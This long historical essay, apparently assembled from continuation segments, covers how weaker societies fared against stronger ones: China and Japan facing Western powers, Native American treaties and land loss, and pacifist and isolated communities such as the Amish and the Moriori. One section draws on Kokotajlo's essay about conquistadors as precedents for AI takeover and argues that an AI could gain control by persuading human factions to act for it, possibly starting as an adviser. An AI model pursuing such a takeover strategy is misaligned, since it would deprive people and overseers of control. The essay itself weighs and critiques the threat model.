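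In January 1841, British and Chinese negotiators agreed that Britain would receive Hong Kong and six million silver dollars, but both governments rejected the deal. The emperor thought his negotiator had given away too much, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, thought his had obtained too little. The fighting continued until British ships blocked the canal that carried grain to Beijing and threatened Nanjing. Under the treaty of 1842, China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million dollars.

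This pattern closely matches the two effects Powell described. British success in battle led Palmerston to expect more, and the Chinese government was not yet ready to concede even the smaller amount. Chinese commanders made the problem worse by sending the emperor false reports of victories, so he did not know how weak his position was. The officials who did know had good reason not to tell him.

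Japan's rulers were better informed. They had restricted foreign contact for two centuries, but Dutch and Chinese traders brought them news of China's defeat. The American commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, in July 1853 with four warships and a letter asking for supplies, good treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and trade. He said he would return for an answer with a larger force. In March 1854 the government agreed, without any fighting, to open two ports to American ships for supplies, but it did not concede general trade.

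Perry's demands were modest next to Britain's, which made them easier to accept, but a government would have been right to worry that one concession would lead to another. In 1858 the American diplomat Townsend Harris pointed to the British and French forces then attacking China and obtained a much broader treaty. Japan opened more ports to trade, lost control over its tariffs and gave up the right to try Americans for crimes committed in Japan.

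But Japan used the peace to close the gap. Two of its regional domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, clashed with Western warships in 1863 and 1864, lost, and began buying Western weapons. In 1868 the two domains helped overthrow the shogun, Japan's military ruler. The new government built a conscript army, factories and a modern legal system. It ended foreigners' legal privileges in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. In 1876, after sending warships to Korea, Japan had itself imposed a treaty much like those it had been forced to sign.

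Giving in worked for Japan partly because the Western powers wanted ports and trade more than they wanted to rule it. Britain, France and Russia were more concerned with China, where they had more to gain, and with events elsewhere. The treaties still helped bring down Japan's government and start a civil war. But Japan spent far less time under foreign restrictions than China did, and it avoided colonial rule.

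### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Some AI risk researchers use these conquests to ask whether an AI system could take over the world from a weak starting position. The best-known example is an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

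Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue that an AI might not need almost magical technology, or more power than everyone else combined, to take over. The conquistadors had neither. They had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and often fought each other. He thinks they won because they had somewhat better technology and more experience of diplomacy and strategy in unfamiliar lands. An AI might similarly begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up as the real ruler. He adds that the cases are suggestive but do not prove anything about AI.

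The history supports part of this. The total strength of each side is a poor guide to who will win when the smaller side can recruit from the larger. Around 99% of the army that took Tenochtitlan was Indigenous, and Clive needed only one disloyal general. An AI with few resources of its own might therefore still gain control if it could persuade people to act for it.

The claim that a modest technological lead is enough has weaker support. The military historian Bret Devereaux describes Native American armies as thousands of years behind Old World farming societies in military technology, though often not in other areas. He suggests that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages as the Spaniards if it could have crossed the ocean. If he is right, the gap was huge in Mexico and Peru, and Afonso's conquests are the only one of the three cases in which it was small. Even Afonso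 had much better ships, and he took ports and did not try to govern large populations.

Matthew Barnett argued in a reply to the essay that epidemics were the main cause of the American conquests, so the conquests provide little evidence about technology or strategy. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had killed 90% of the Aztecs, the survivors would still have far outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its strength, because it can no longer organise itself.

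Kokotajlo checked his view by writing down predictions before reading more history, and reported the results in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He had briefly limited his thesis to times of chaos, but dropped that limit after reading three histories. He also concluded that Cortés had better than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly better than 50%, because Cortés had already ruled Mexico for months before it arrived. The timing is a good point against Barnett, since the first alliances and the capture of Moctezuma came before the epidemic. But the history Kokotajlo used for this check dates from the first half of the nineteenth century, and the claim that Cortés ruled through Moctezuma comes largely from Cortés himself, who was writing to the king to justify an expedition that his superior had tried to stop. Some modern historians, including Restall, doubt that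 Cortés had anything like that much control.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Kokotajlo denies choosing his cases unfairly. He says that all three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that the conquistadors' successes were not a few among many failures. But Restall says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions also pointed to the slow conquest of the Maya and to how little the Portuguese achieved in China and Japan. Kokotajlo's essay also says that Afonso had carried out his plan by 1513, but that year Afonso failed to capture Aden, which left Muslim merchants' route through the Red Sea open.

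A small force may still sometimes win, but these failures should affect how likely we think that is. A low success rate is also less reassuring when there are many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, because both sides can learn from earlier ones. Pizarro spoke to Cortés before leaving for Peru, but the Incas seem to have known nothing about the conquest of Mexico, and Atahualpa walked into much the same trap as Moctezuma. The Japanese officials who met Perry had been hearing about China's defeat for more than ten years, and they never gave him a reason to attack.

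## Trade, treaties and dispossession in North America

Native nations in North America often got tolerable terms from Europeans while each side needed the other. They lost nearly all their land after settlers outnumbered them and no longer needed their trade or military help. They ceded much of it by treaty, without a battle.

### When each side needed the other

The historian Richard White describes an early balance of this kind around the Great Lakes in *The Middle Ground* (1991). In the late 1600s the French had few traders, soldiers and missionaries there. They wanted furs and needed allies against the British and the Iroquois, a powerful confederacy to the east. The region's Algonquian-speaking peoples wanted guns, metal tools and cloth, as well as someone to mediate their quarrels.

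Neither the French nor the Algonquians could make the other follow their rules, so they worked out new ones. For example, French law punished murder by executing the killer, while Algonquian families expected gifts or a captive in place of the dead person. French officers and village leaders negotiated compromises between the two customs.

The British learned how much this arrangement had depended on Native strength. After defeating France, they cut back the gifts that the French had given their Native allies, and in 1763 warriors from many nations, including the Odawa leader Pontiac, captured eight British forts. Britain resumed many of the gifts and banned settlement west of the Appalachian Mountains, though it could not keep settlers out.

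White ends his account around 1815, when Britain made peace with the United States and abandoned its Native allies. Those allies then had no rival power to turn to, and the United States needed little from them except land. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains similarly explains that colonial powers first made treaties because they could not defeat Native nations, but that after 1812 the population balance shifted and land became "a buyer's market".

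On the southern Plains, Europeans were the weaker side for much longer. In *The Comanche Empire* (2008), the historian Pekka Hämäläinen argues that the Comanches dominated the region from about 1750 to 1850. Their horses came originally from Spanish herds, and they grew rich by trading horses, bison hides and captives. Spanish officials gave them gifts in exchange for peace. Hämäläinen thinks the Comanches could have destroyed some of the Spanish settlements but preferred to keep them as a source of goods and livestock. Comanche raids later left northern Mexico too poor and divided to put up much resistance when the United States invaded in 1846.

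Some historians object to the word "empire" because the Comanche bands had no central government. But Hämäläinen's evidence shows that a people without factories or ships could dominate colonists where horsemanship mattered most. It also shows that the Comanches, as the stronger side, left the colonists in place because they were useful, but stole from them and kidnapped people. Epidemics, drought and the loss of the bison then weakened the Comanches, and the last independent bands surrendered to the US Army in 1875.

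There were also capability gaps between Native nations. In *The Expansion of the Western Sioux* (1978), White writes that for most tribes of the northern and central Plains, the crucial invasion was not necessarily the white one. This helps explain why Crow and Arikara scouts later helped the US Army fight the Sioux.

### Raid or trade

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney asked why Native nations and settlers came to fight more often if both did better by negotiating. Their answer depends on the relative costs of taking land and buying it, according to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*.

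A hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers and 40 to the nation living on it. A fight would cost the settlers 30 and the nation 10, and arranging a sale would cost the settlers 15. If each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 20 to the settlers and 10 to the nation. The settlers would pay up to 65 to avoid a fight, and the nation would accept as little as 10. The other rows show what happens if the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90%, and if taxpayers elsewhere then bear nine-tenths of the settlers' costs of fighting:

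| | Value of fighting to the settlers | Prices both sides prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 20 | 10 to 65 |
| Settlers much stronger | 60 | 0 to 25 |
| Settlers much stronger, taxpayers pay for the war | 87 | None |

As in the basic bargaining model, greater settler strength lowers the price of the land without causing a war. If the two sides are equally strong, a price between 40 and 65 would leave both better off than before. If the settlers are much stronger, they will pay no more than 25, so any sale the Native nation can get leaves it worse off. When taxpayers pay for the war, the settlers would rather fight than arrange a sale, even if the land were free. Their country as a whole would still be better off buying the land for any price below 25.

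Anderson and McChesney gave the standing army the same role as the taxpayers in this example. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The United States expanded its army for the Mexican War of 1846–48 and again for the Civil War of 1861–65. According to an account of the argument in Consortium News, the larger army let settlers and railway companies pass on the costs of taking land. Officers also had reason to want battles, which could win them promotion.

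The numbers of treaties and battles roughly fit this theory. According to a summary by the journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles increased sharply while treaties ceased. A summary from the International Center for Law and Economics, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, puts the end of the peaceful period at about 1830.

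### What the counts leave out

The number of battles depends on what counts as one. A 1932 historical atlas counts 160 between the Revolution and 1890, while lists that include small skirmishes have more than a thousand. Congress had ratified about 368 treaties when it stopped making them in 1871, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. The end of treaties was also partly a change of legal form, because the government then took land through statutes and presidential orders, some of which followed negotiations.

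The timing also fits the army explanation only in part. The army shrank from about 57,000 soldiers in 1867 to about 27,000 a decade later, while the fighting on the Plains continued. It was still larger than before the Civil War, when it had about 16,000 soldiers, so the explanation could still be right. But other things also changed in those years, such as the building of railways across the Plains.

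A treaty isn't necessarily a fair trade. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) describes using software to compare the language of about 600 treaties and later agreements from 1784 to 1911 and place them on a scale of harshness. He found that the terms grew harsher from the 1820s, as the United States became more powerful, although he had expected that the 1871 reform might have changed them. Harsh wording is only a rough measure of what a nation lost. Still, the terms were worsening in a decade when treaties far outnumbered battles, so peace in those years is weak evidence of how Native nations were faring.

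Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object to treating raiding and trading as alternatives. In their model, the settlers first decide how much violence or disruption to use, and the Indigenous group decides how much to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and a refusal leads to war. The settlers use violence early because it lowers the price they must pay later. Disruption could include settling nearby and killing the game that the Indigenous group depended on for food, which made the land worth less to the group before any offer was made.

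This seems to describe many treaties better than free exchange does. Some statistical evidence also supports it. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) concluded from treaty data that the government had used its military strength to lower the prices it paid.

Anderson and McChesney also model each side as a single actor, but federal officials often wanted to avoid wars that settlers provoked. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that settlements on Native land could cost other citizens a thousand times their value in war taxes. In 1807 Congress authorised the army to remove illegal settlers, but the army rarely did so, and settlers later gained enough political influence to have such settlement legalised. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, federal policy repeatedly failed because settlers refused to comply. In California, federal negotiators signed 18 treaties in 1851 that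 promised more than 100 Native nations about 8.5 million acres. The state's senators opposed the treaties, the Senate rejected them, and the nations lost their land without payment.

The United States acted as a single buyer of Native land. A 1790 law barred private citizens and states from buying it directly, so Native nations could not invite rival bids, while the government could make them compete to sell. In 1804 William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, bought land from the Delaware that the Piankashaw also claimed. Within two weeks the Piankashaw agreed to sell too, fearing they would otherwise get nothing. In the early 1800s Native nations often received about two cents an acre for land that the government then sold for at least two dollars an acre.

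### The Cherokee and the Supreme Court

The Cherokee tried to protect themselves by adopting many of the stronger side's institutions. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution modelled partly on the US Constitution, an elected legislature, courts and a newspaper in English and Cherokee. Many were farmers, and some of the wealthiest owned plantations worked by enslaved Black people.

Georgia still wanted Cherokee land, and the constitution of 1827 may have made the state more hostile by declaring the Cherokee a sovereign nation. The federal government had promised Georgia in 1802 that it would eventually buy out Native claims there. Prospectors then found gold on Cherokee land, and Georgia declared that its own laws applied to the territory. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorised the president to exchange Native land in the east for land west of the Mississippi.

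In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokee Nation's case against Georgia, ruling that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. The following year it heard an appeal from Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. This time the court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson, who supported removal, did nothing to make the state respect Cherokee sovereignty.

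In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up all the nation's land in the east for $5 million and land in the west. They believed that removal was inevitable and that delay would bring worse terms, but they had no authority to sign for the nation. The elected chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate approved the treaty with one vote more than the required two-thirds. Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died in the camps or on the journey west, although estimates vary widely.

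The Cherokee's institutions helped them win allies and a legal victory, and may have delayed their removal. But the ruling depended on the stronger side's own government to enforce it, so it could not work like the binding agreements in the bargaining models. A comparison with Michigan suggests that demand for the land mattered more. Federal officials urged Native communities there to move west too, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. Some of those who stayed bought land with money from earlier treaties. Michigan was colder and less attractive to farmers than Georgia, and settlers put less pressure on the government to remove Native people.

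### How much land they lost

Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, made the most comprehensive estimate of the total land loss. They used treaties, court records, government reports and information from tribes to map where each tribe had lived in what is now the contiguous United States, and compared those areas with the land federal or state governments recognise as tribal today.

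The area with any recorded tribal presence fell from about 7 million square kilometres to about 427,000, a loss of 93.9%. Many tribes had shared land or occupied the same place at different times. When Farrell and colleagues counted such land once for each tribe, the loss was 98.9%. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land today. The others have, on average, 2.6% of the area they once had.

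The remaining land is also hotter and drier on average, and less likely to lie above oil and gas. The results for farming were mixed, because this land is also lower and less rugged.

Farrell and colleagues recorded historical land by county, so a tribe that used one corner of a county is credited with all of it. They measured present land much more finely, and this mismatch exaggerates the decline. But the decline is also understated, because the historical records miss some tribes and the present-day total includes large areas of Oklahoma where non-Native people own most of the land. The 98.9% figure counts each place almost eight times on average, once for each tribe recorded there, so the 93.9% figure is the better estimate of how much of the country Native peoples lost. Neither figure separates land that tribes sold willingly from land that others took by force.

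### Leverage, numbers and disease

A widening gap in military power is only one possible explanation for these losses. Disease killed a large share of the Native population, often before settlers arrived in large numbers, and left survivors less able to resist or bargain. The settler population also grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, partly through immigration. Even a few settlers in a neighbouring county made it more likely that a Native nation would give up land within the decade.

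Settler numbers and demand for land seem to explain the timing better than weapons do. Treaty terms worsened in the 1820s, long before repeating rifles or railways reached the Plains. Canada fought far fewer battles with Native nations than the United States did, but it acquired most of its prairies by treaty and confined their inhabitants to small reserves. In the early 1880s it withheld food from starving Cree who had not accepted a treaty or moved to a reserve. A large army may help explain why the United States fought so much, but it was not necessary for taking Native land.

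Native nations got better terms when they negotiated from strength, but those terms seldom lasted once the strength was gone. In 1868, after the Lakota (western Sioux) and their allies had forced the US Army to abandon three forts, a treaty guaranteed them a large reservation that included the Black Hills. The treaty required three-quarters of adult men to consent to any further sale of land. Prospectors found gold in the Black Hills in 1874, war followed, and Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of only about a tenth of the men. This was a commitment problem of the kind the bargaining models describe.

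The treaties did have some value much later, when American courts became more willing to enforce them. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, but they refused the money because they wanted the land back. In 2020 the Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the reservation promised to the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in the 1830s, though the ruling concerned criminal jurisdiction and returned no land.

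## Communities that refuse technology or arms

Communities that refuse their neighbours' technology or weapons can survive beside much stronger societies, and a few are thriving. But refusal rarely protects them by itself. Most survivors have had a government that tolerated them, land that nobody else badly wanted, or somewhere else to go.

These communities can be compared by what they refused, what the stronger society wanted from them, who or what protected them, and whether the protection lasted.

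### How the Amish choose technology

The Amish are a Christian group who refuse military service and travel by horse and buggy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. The population doubles about every 20 years because families have five or more children on average and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults.

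The Amish have no general rule against new inventions. Each district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, decides for itself which to accept. Jameson Wetmore, a researcher at Arizona State University quoted in UnHerd, gives the example of a man who gets tired of his axe and starts using a chainsaw. His neighbours may disapprove, but nobody stops him at first. Every six months the district discusses such changes and decides whether it wants them. Many Amish use telephones but keep them in a small shed outside the home. Wetmore says a community that accepts television or the car is no longer Amish.

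*Why We Need Amistics for AI*, in The New Atlantis, recommends this method for AI. The method depends on other people using each technology first, so that the Amish can watch what happens. The Amish also depend on outsiders to buy their furniture and farm produce, to work as their drivers, and to treat them in hospital when they are seriously ill. They are protected by police and armed forces that they refuse to join. In the largest settlements most men no longer farm, partly because land there is so expensive. Amish families founded 43 new settlements in the past year, and Elizabethtown College lists affordable farmland among the usual reasons for moving.

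### Where American law makes room for them

The Amish object to Social Security, the national pension system, because they believe it is their religious duty to look after their own elderly and needy. After Congress extended the system to self-employed farmers in the 1950s, some refused to pay. In 1961 tax authorities seized three horses from Valentine Byler, who owed $308.96, while he was working them in his field. Capitalism Magazine's *The Amish Against The Feds* (2000) describes a national uproar, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed people with such beliefs.

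The exemption has strict conditions. Applicants must give up the benefits and belong to a sect that provides for its dependent members, according to the Social Security Administration's *SSNs for the Amish and Mennonites (and Other Religious Exempt Communities)* (2024). Under a clause quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Varga v. United States* (1979), the sect must also have existed continuously since the end of 1950, so a community founded today with the same beliefs as the Amish would not qualify. The plaintiff in that case had his own religious objections but did not belong to a qualifying sect, and he lost.

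The best-known Amish victory in court is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin had fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers, reasoning that one or two more years of school would do little to prepare children for Amish life and could endanger the community's survival. It also noted that the Amish had supported themselves for centuries, and doubted that many other groups could make as strong a case.

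Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the court had considered the parents' wishes and largely ignored the children's. His objection also affects how we should read the high retention rate. Many young people may stay because they like Amish life, but leaving is harder with only eight years of schooling.

The exemptions have limits. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an Amish farmer and carpenter had to pay Social Security tax for his employees, although Congress later exempted Amish workers with Amish employers. New York ended religious exemptions from school vaccination in 2019, after a measles outbreak in Orthodox Jewish communities. *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines* (Curtis, 2026) reports that the state fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 in 2022. The Supreme Court told the Second Circuit to reconsider the case,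 *Miller v. McDonald*, in light of a new ruling on parents' religious rights. In June 2026, the Second Circuit again upheld the law, even though it considered the parents' claim under *Yoder*. By October the Amish were asking the Supreme Court to step in again.

A dispute in Minnesota began when Mille Lacs County moved its building permits online. According to a lawyer for two Amish congregations there, quoted by Hallowell (2026) in *First Liberty*, many members built homes without permits because the county long offered no paper form. The county later introduced one with an extra $50 fee, and one man went to jail for building and living in his home. The county may disagree with this account, but the case shows how a group can break the law simply because the society around it has changed its technology.

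American governments seem readiest to exempt the Amish when doing so places little burden on other people. Self-employed Amish who pay no Social Security tax also draw no pension, whereas unvaccinated children can spread measles. The Amish are also only about 0.1% of the US population, but if they kept doubling every 20 years, there would be more than 3 million of them in 60 years. Exempting them would then burden others more, though they would also have more customers and potential voters on their side.

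### Mennonites and Hutterites in Russia

The Mennonites and Hutterites, who share the Amish belief that Christians should not fight, show how a government can break a promise when its needs change. By the late eighteenth century Russia had conquered large areas of steppe north of the Black Sea and wanted farmers to settle there, so Catherine the Great invited foreigners. Mennonites began arriving from the area around Danzig in 1789. In 1800 her son, Tsar Paul, gave them a charter that permanently exempted them from military service.

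By the 1870s the land was settled, and Russia wanted soldiers because it had lost the Crimean War and seen Prussia's conscript army defeat France. The government ended the colonists' special status in 1871 and introduced general conscription in 1874. In the terms of the bargaining models, the Mennonites' exemption from military service had a commitment problem, because the tsars had promised it when they needed the Mennonites to come and nobody could enforce the promise afterwards.

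The Mennonites still had some leverage, because they were productive farmers who could leave. About a third of them, some 18,000 people, moved to North America over the following decade. Alarmed, the government sent a general to persuade the others to stay, and it let their young men work in state forests instead of joining the army.

This compromise lasted until the tsars fell. During the civil war that followed, armed bands attacked the wealthy and lightly defended Mennonite villages and killed hundreds of people. Some young Mennonites took up arms to defend their villages, which may have made the attacks worse. The Soviet government then took the Mennonites' farms and later deported many of them to Siberia and Central Asia. Those who had left in the 1870s had given up land and houses but fared much better.

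### The Hutterites in 1918

Nearly all of Russia's Hutterites, about 1,250 people, moved to what is now South Dakota in the 1870s. They hold property in common and live in farming colonies. They refuse arms but accept most technology, including modern farm machinery, unlike the Amish. President Ulysses Grant had told their delegates that he could not exempt them from military service, but his government thought a war requiring conscripts was unlikely in the next 50 years.

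The United States introduced conscription in 1917. The law let members of peace churches avoid combat, but they still had to report to army camps and take non-combat roles. Four Hutterites, the brothers Joseph, Michael and David Hofer and their relative Jacob Wipf, refused to put on uniforms or obey military orders. A court martial sentenced them to 20 years in prison. At Alcatraz, guards kept them in dark, damp cells and chained their hands to the bars above them for hours each day. The army moved them to Fort Leavenworth in Kansas in November 1918, after the war ended, and Joseph and Michael died there within about two weeks. The army said they died of pneumonia, while the Hutterites blamed their treatment.

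Neighbours also resented the Hutterite colonies for speaking German and refusing to buy war bonds, and some seized one colony's cattle and sheep and sold them to pay for bonds. Most of the colonies moved to Canada, which in 1899 had promised Hutterites exemption from military service. During the Second World War the United States let conscientious objectors do civilian work in camps run by the peace churches, a large improvement on 1918. But in 1942 Alberta banned land sales to Hutterites, and it restricted their land purchases until 1973.

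The Hutterites now number roughly 50,000. They wanted the same thing throughout, but governments treated them differently depending on whether there was a war and how much the public disliked them.

### The Moriori

The Moriori had no government to protect them. They lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and had followed a ban on killing for 24 generations, which they called Nunuku's Law after the chief who introduced it. The ban worked well while everyone on the islands accepted it and nobody else could reach them.

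In the early nineteenth century, European ships brought seal hunters, whalers and new diseases. Māori crew members reported back in New Zealand that the islands had plentiful food and people who did not fight. In November and December 1835, about 900 people from two Māori groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived in two voyages on a European ship, the *Rodney*. They had guns and years of experience in war. Better-armed enemies had forced them from their home region of Taranaki, and they wanted land.

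The first group arrived weak from the crowded voyage, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. When the newcomers' intentions became clear, Moriori men met at Te Awapātiki. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, the younger men wanted to drive the newcomers out and pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered them two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's Law was a sacred covenant with their gods. They prevailed, and the Moriori prepared to share their land and resources.

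The invaders walked across the islands to claim them, killing some of the inhabitants and enslaving the rest. In 1862 the surviving elders listed the people who had been alive in 1835, apart from many children whose names they could not recall. *1862 Moriori Petition* (2018) gives the totals:

| | People |
|---|---|
| Named on the elders' list | 1,663 |
| Killed by the invaders | 226 |
| Died later, many of them in slavery | 1,336 |
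| Still alive in 1862 | 101 |

The population in 1835, including the missing children, was probably about 2,000, the figure Quakers NZ gives. It would then have fallen by 95% in 27 years. European diseases caused some of the deaths and would have killed many Moriori even without an invasion. Slavery and grief would have made the diseases deadlier, and the elders attributed many deaths to *kongenge*, or despair.

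We can't know whether fighting would have saved the Moriori. Their best chance was probably in the 18 days between the two landings, when only about half of the invaders had arrived and many were still weak. Later they would have faced experienced soldiers with muskets, and more could have followed from New Zealand. Even so, it is hard to see how resistance could have ended much worse for them.

British rule at first did little to help the Moriori. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, but slavery continued until a magistrate announced its end in 1863. By 1870 nearly all the invaders had gone back to Taranaki. A land court nevertheless awarded the invaders 97.3% of the main island and the Moriori 2.7%, because its rule favoured whoever had held the land in 1840, five years after the invasion. Descendants of the Moriori signed a settlement with the New Zealand government in 2020, which took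 legal effect two years later, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures*.

### Uncontacted peoples

The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, refuse contact with outsiders and shoot arrows at people who land. They have good reason to be wary. A British expedition kidnapped several islanders in 1880, and Outlook Business' *American Arrested for Trespassing on North Sentinel Island* says they fell ill and later died. The Sentinelese killed two fishermen who drifted ashore in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018.

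The Sentinelese can keep out fishermen and missionaries with arrows, but they could not keep out the Indian state, which has chosen to stay away. The Andaman and Nicobar Gazette's *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* (1956) lets officials ban outsiders from reserved areas, with up to a year in prison for entering without a permit. An Indian minister described the current policy as "eyes-on and hands-off" in NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* (2019). Ships and aircraft patrol the reserve, which includes five kilometres of sea around the island. The minister put the population at 50, but nobody has been able to count the islanders properly.

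The 1956 regulation also covers Great Nicobar, home to the Shompen, most of whom avoid outsiders too. India plans to build a large port, a city and a military base there, close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes. The regulation allows officials to give unoccupied reserved land to outsiders when they consider it in the public interest. The Sentinelese and the Shompen live under the same law and government, but India has a use for the Shompen's island. Protection is incomplete even on North Sentinel. In Mongabay's *India's isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), Manish Chandi, a researcher who worked with the islands' tribes for decades, says that poachers and commercial trawlers often enter the buffer zones and take fish and turtles that island communities need.

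Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. They know that outsiders exist and choose to avoid them. Few refuse all outside technology, since most have obtained metal tools by trading, raiding or finding them. The report estimates how many of the groups face each of the main threats:

| Threat | Share of groups |
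|---|---|
| Logging | Nearly 65% |
| Mining | More than 40% |
| Drug gangs | More than 30% |
| Agribusiness | More than 20% |
| Missionaries | More than one in six |

Most intruders on the land of uncontacted groups want timber, minerals or the land itself, and have no interest in ruling anyone. They can still destroy a people through disease, which typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted group in the Brazilian Amazon. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, warns that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years if nothing changes. This is a judgement about current threats, not a statistical forecast. The organisation counted only 70 groups in 2000, but the rise since then mostly reflects better evidence.

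Until the 1980s Brazil sent out expeditions to make contact with isolated groups. So many people died that in 1987 Brazil became the first country to adopt a policy of leaving them alone. The policy works only where the government also keeps others out, and it is often slow to do so. Officials confirmed in 1999 that an isolated group of Kawahiva lived in an area of Mato Grosso that loggers were invading. Officials finished physically marking the borders of the group's territory in July 2026, according to Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026). Another 36 groups in Brazil live on land with no protected status.

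### Mountains as protection in Southeast Asia

For centuries, mountains protected many people in Southeast Asia in much the same way. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that many of the region's hill peoples descended from people who had fled lowland states. He calls their highlands Zomia, an area of about 2.5 million square kilometres stretching from Vietnam to north-east India.

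Lowland kingdoms had plenty of land but too few workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they often raided for slaves. Scott thinks hill peoples chose ways of living that made them hard to capture or tax. They moved their fields every few years and grew root crops, which a tax collector could not easily count or carry away. They had few permanent leaders whom a king could hold responsible, and he suggests that some even gave up writing.

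A kingdom could defeat any hill village it reached, but armies moved slowly through steep forest and could not stay long. Scott says his account does not apply after about 1950, when roads, railways, telephones and aircraft let governments reach the hills. States also began to want the highlands for timber, minerals, settlers and secure borders.

The historian Victor Lieberman (2010) objects that Scott uses almost no sources in Burmese and exaggerates how much lowland kings depended on capturing people. He points out that peoples in Borneo's interior also moved their fields and spoke many different languages, although no powerful state was chasing them. These habits may simply suit forested hills. The anthropologist Hjorleifur Jonsson argues that Scott overlooks how often hill peoples sought trade and alliances with lowland rulers.

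These are strong objections to Scott's account of why hill societies developed as they did, and his claim about writing is especially speculative. They do less to weaken the point most relevant here, that difficult terrain limited what stronger states could do until transport improved. Quinine and steamships reduced similar limits in tropical Africa.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is the usual example of a whole country that gave up a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argues that Japan then went back to swords. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, restricted gunmaking to a few places and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thinks the samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained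 swordsman. He hoped the example would show that countries could also give up nuclear weapons.

Historians of Japan have objected that the country never really gave up guns. Regional lords kept them in their armouries, and samurai continued to practise with them. David Howell (2009) describes guns as common farm tools, which villagers used against wild boar and deer. The shoguns tried to license and control these guns but did not get rid of them.

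Weapons in Japan stopped improving rapidly, and peace explains this better than a dislike of guns. After the government crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for over two centuries. This fits Hoffman's argument that rulers improve their weapons by fighting. The controls on weapons were also partly a tool of domination, because they helped the shoguns stay stronger than everyone else in Japan.

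Japan could safely fall behind in weaponry because it was hard to reach and no foreign power seriously tried to conquer it. Steam-powered warships ended that safety, and Japan rearmed quickly after Perry's visit. Japan's case is therefore weak evidence that a country can renounce a weapon while its rivals keep improving theirs.

### The communities nobody can study

The surviving communities make refusal look safer than it was, because many others left few traces. The following groups might also have gone unrecorded if officials had found them a few decades later. In 2022 a man died in the Brazilian forest after living alone for about 26 years. Ranchers had probably killed the rest of his people, and nobody knows what they called themselves. Survival International reports that only three remain of the seven Akuntsu who were alive when outsiders contacted them in 1995. The Juma lost at least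 60 people in a massacre in 1964, and their last man died of COVID-19 in 2021.

Pacifist communities have disappeared too. In 1782 Pennsylvania militiamen killed 96 unarmed Delaware people at Gnadenhutten, in Ohio. The victims belonged to a Christian mission and had refused to take sides in the Revolutionary War. One of the world's largest Amish settlements is now in the same part of Ohio. The Amish and the Delaware at the mission both renounced violence, but the militiamen saw the Delaware as enemies, and no government punished the killers.

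Some communities ended without violence. The last Amish congregation in Europe merged with a Mennonite one in 1937, after generations of members had emigrated or joined the society around them. Studying only North America would therefore make the Amish way of life seem more durable than it has been.

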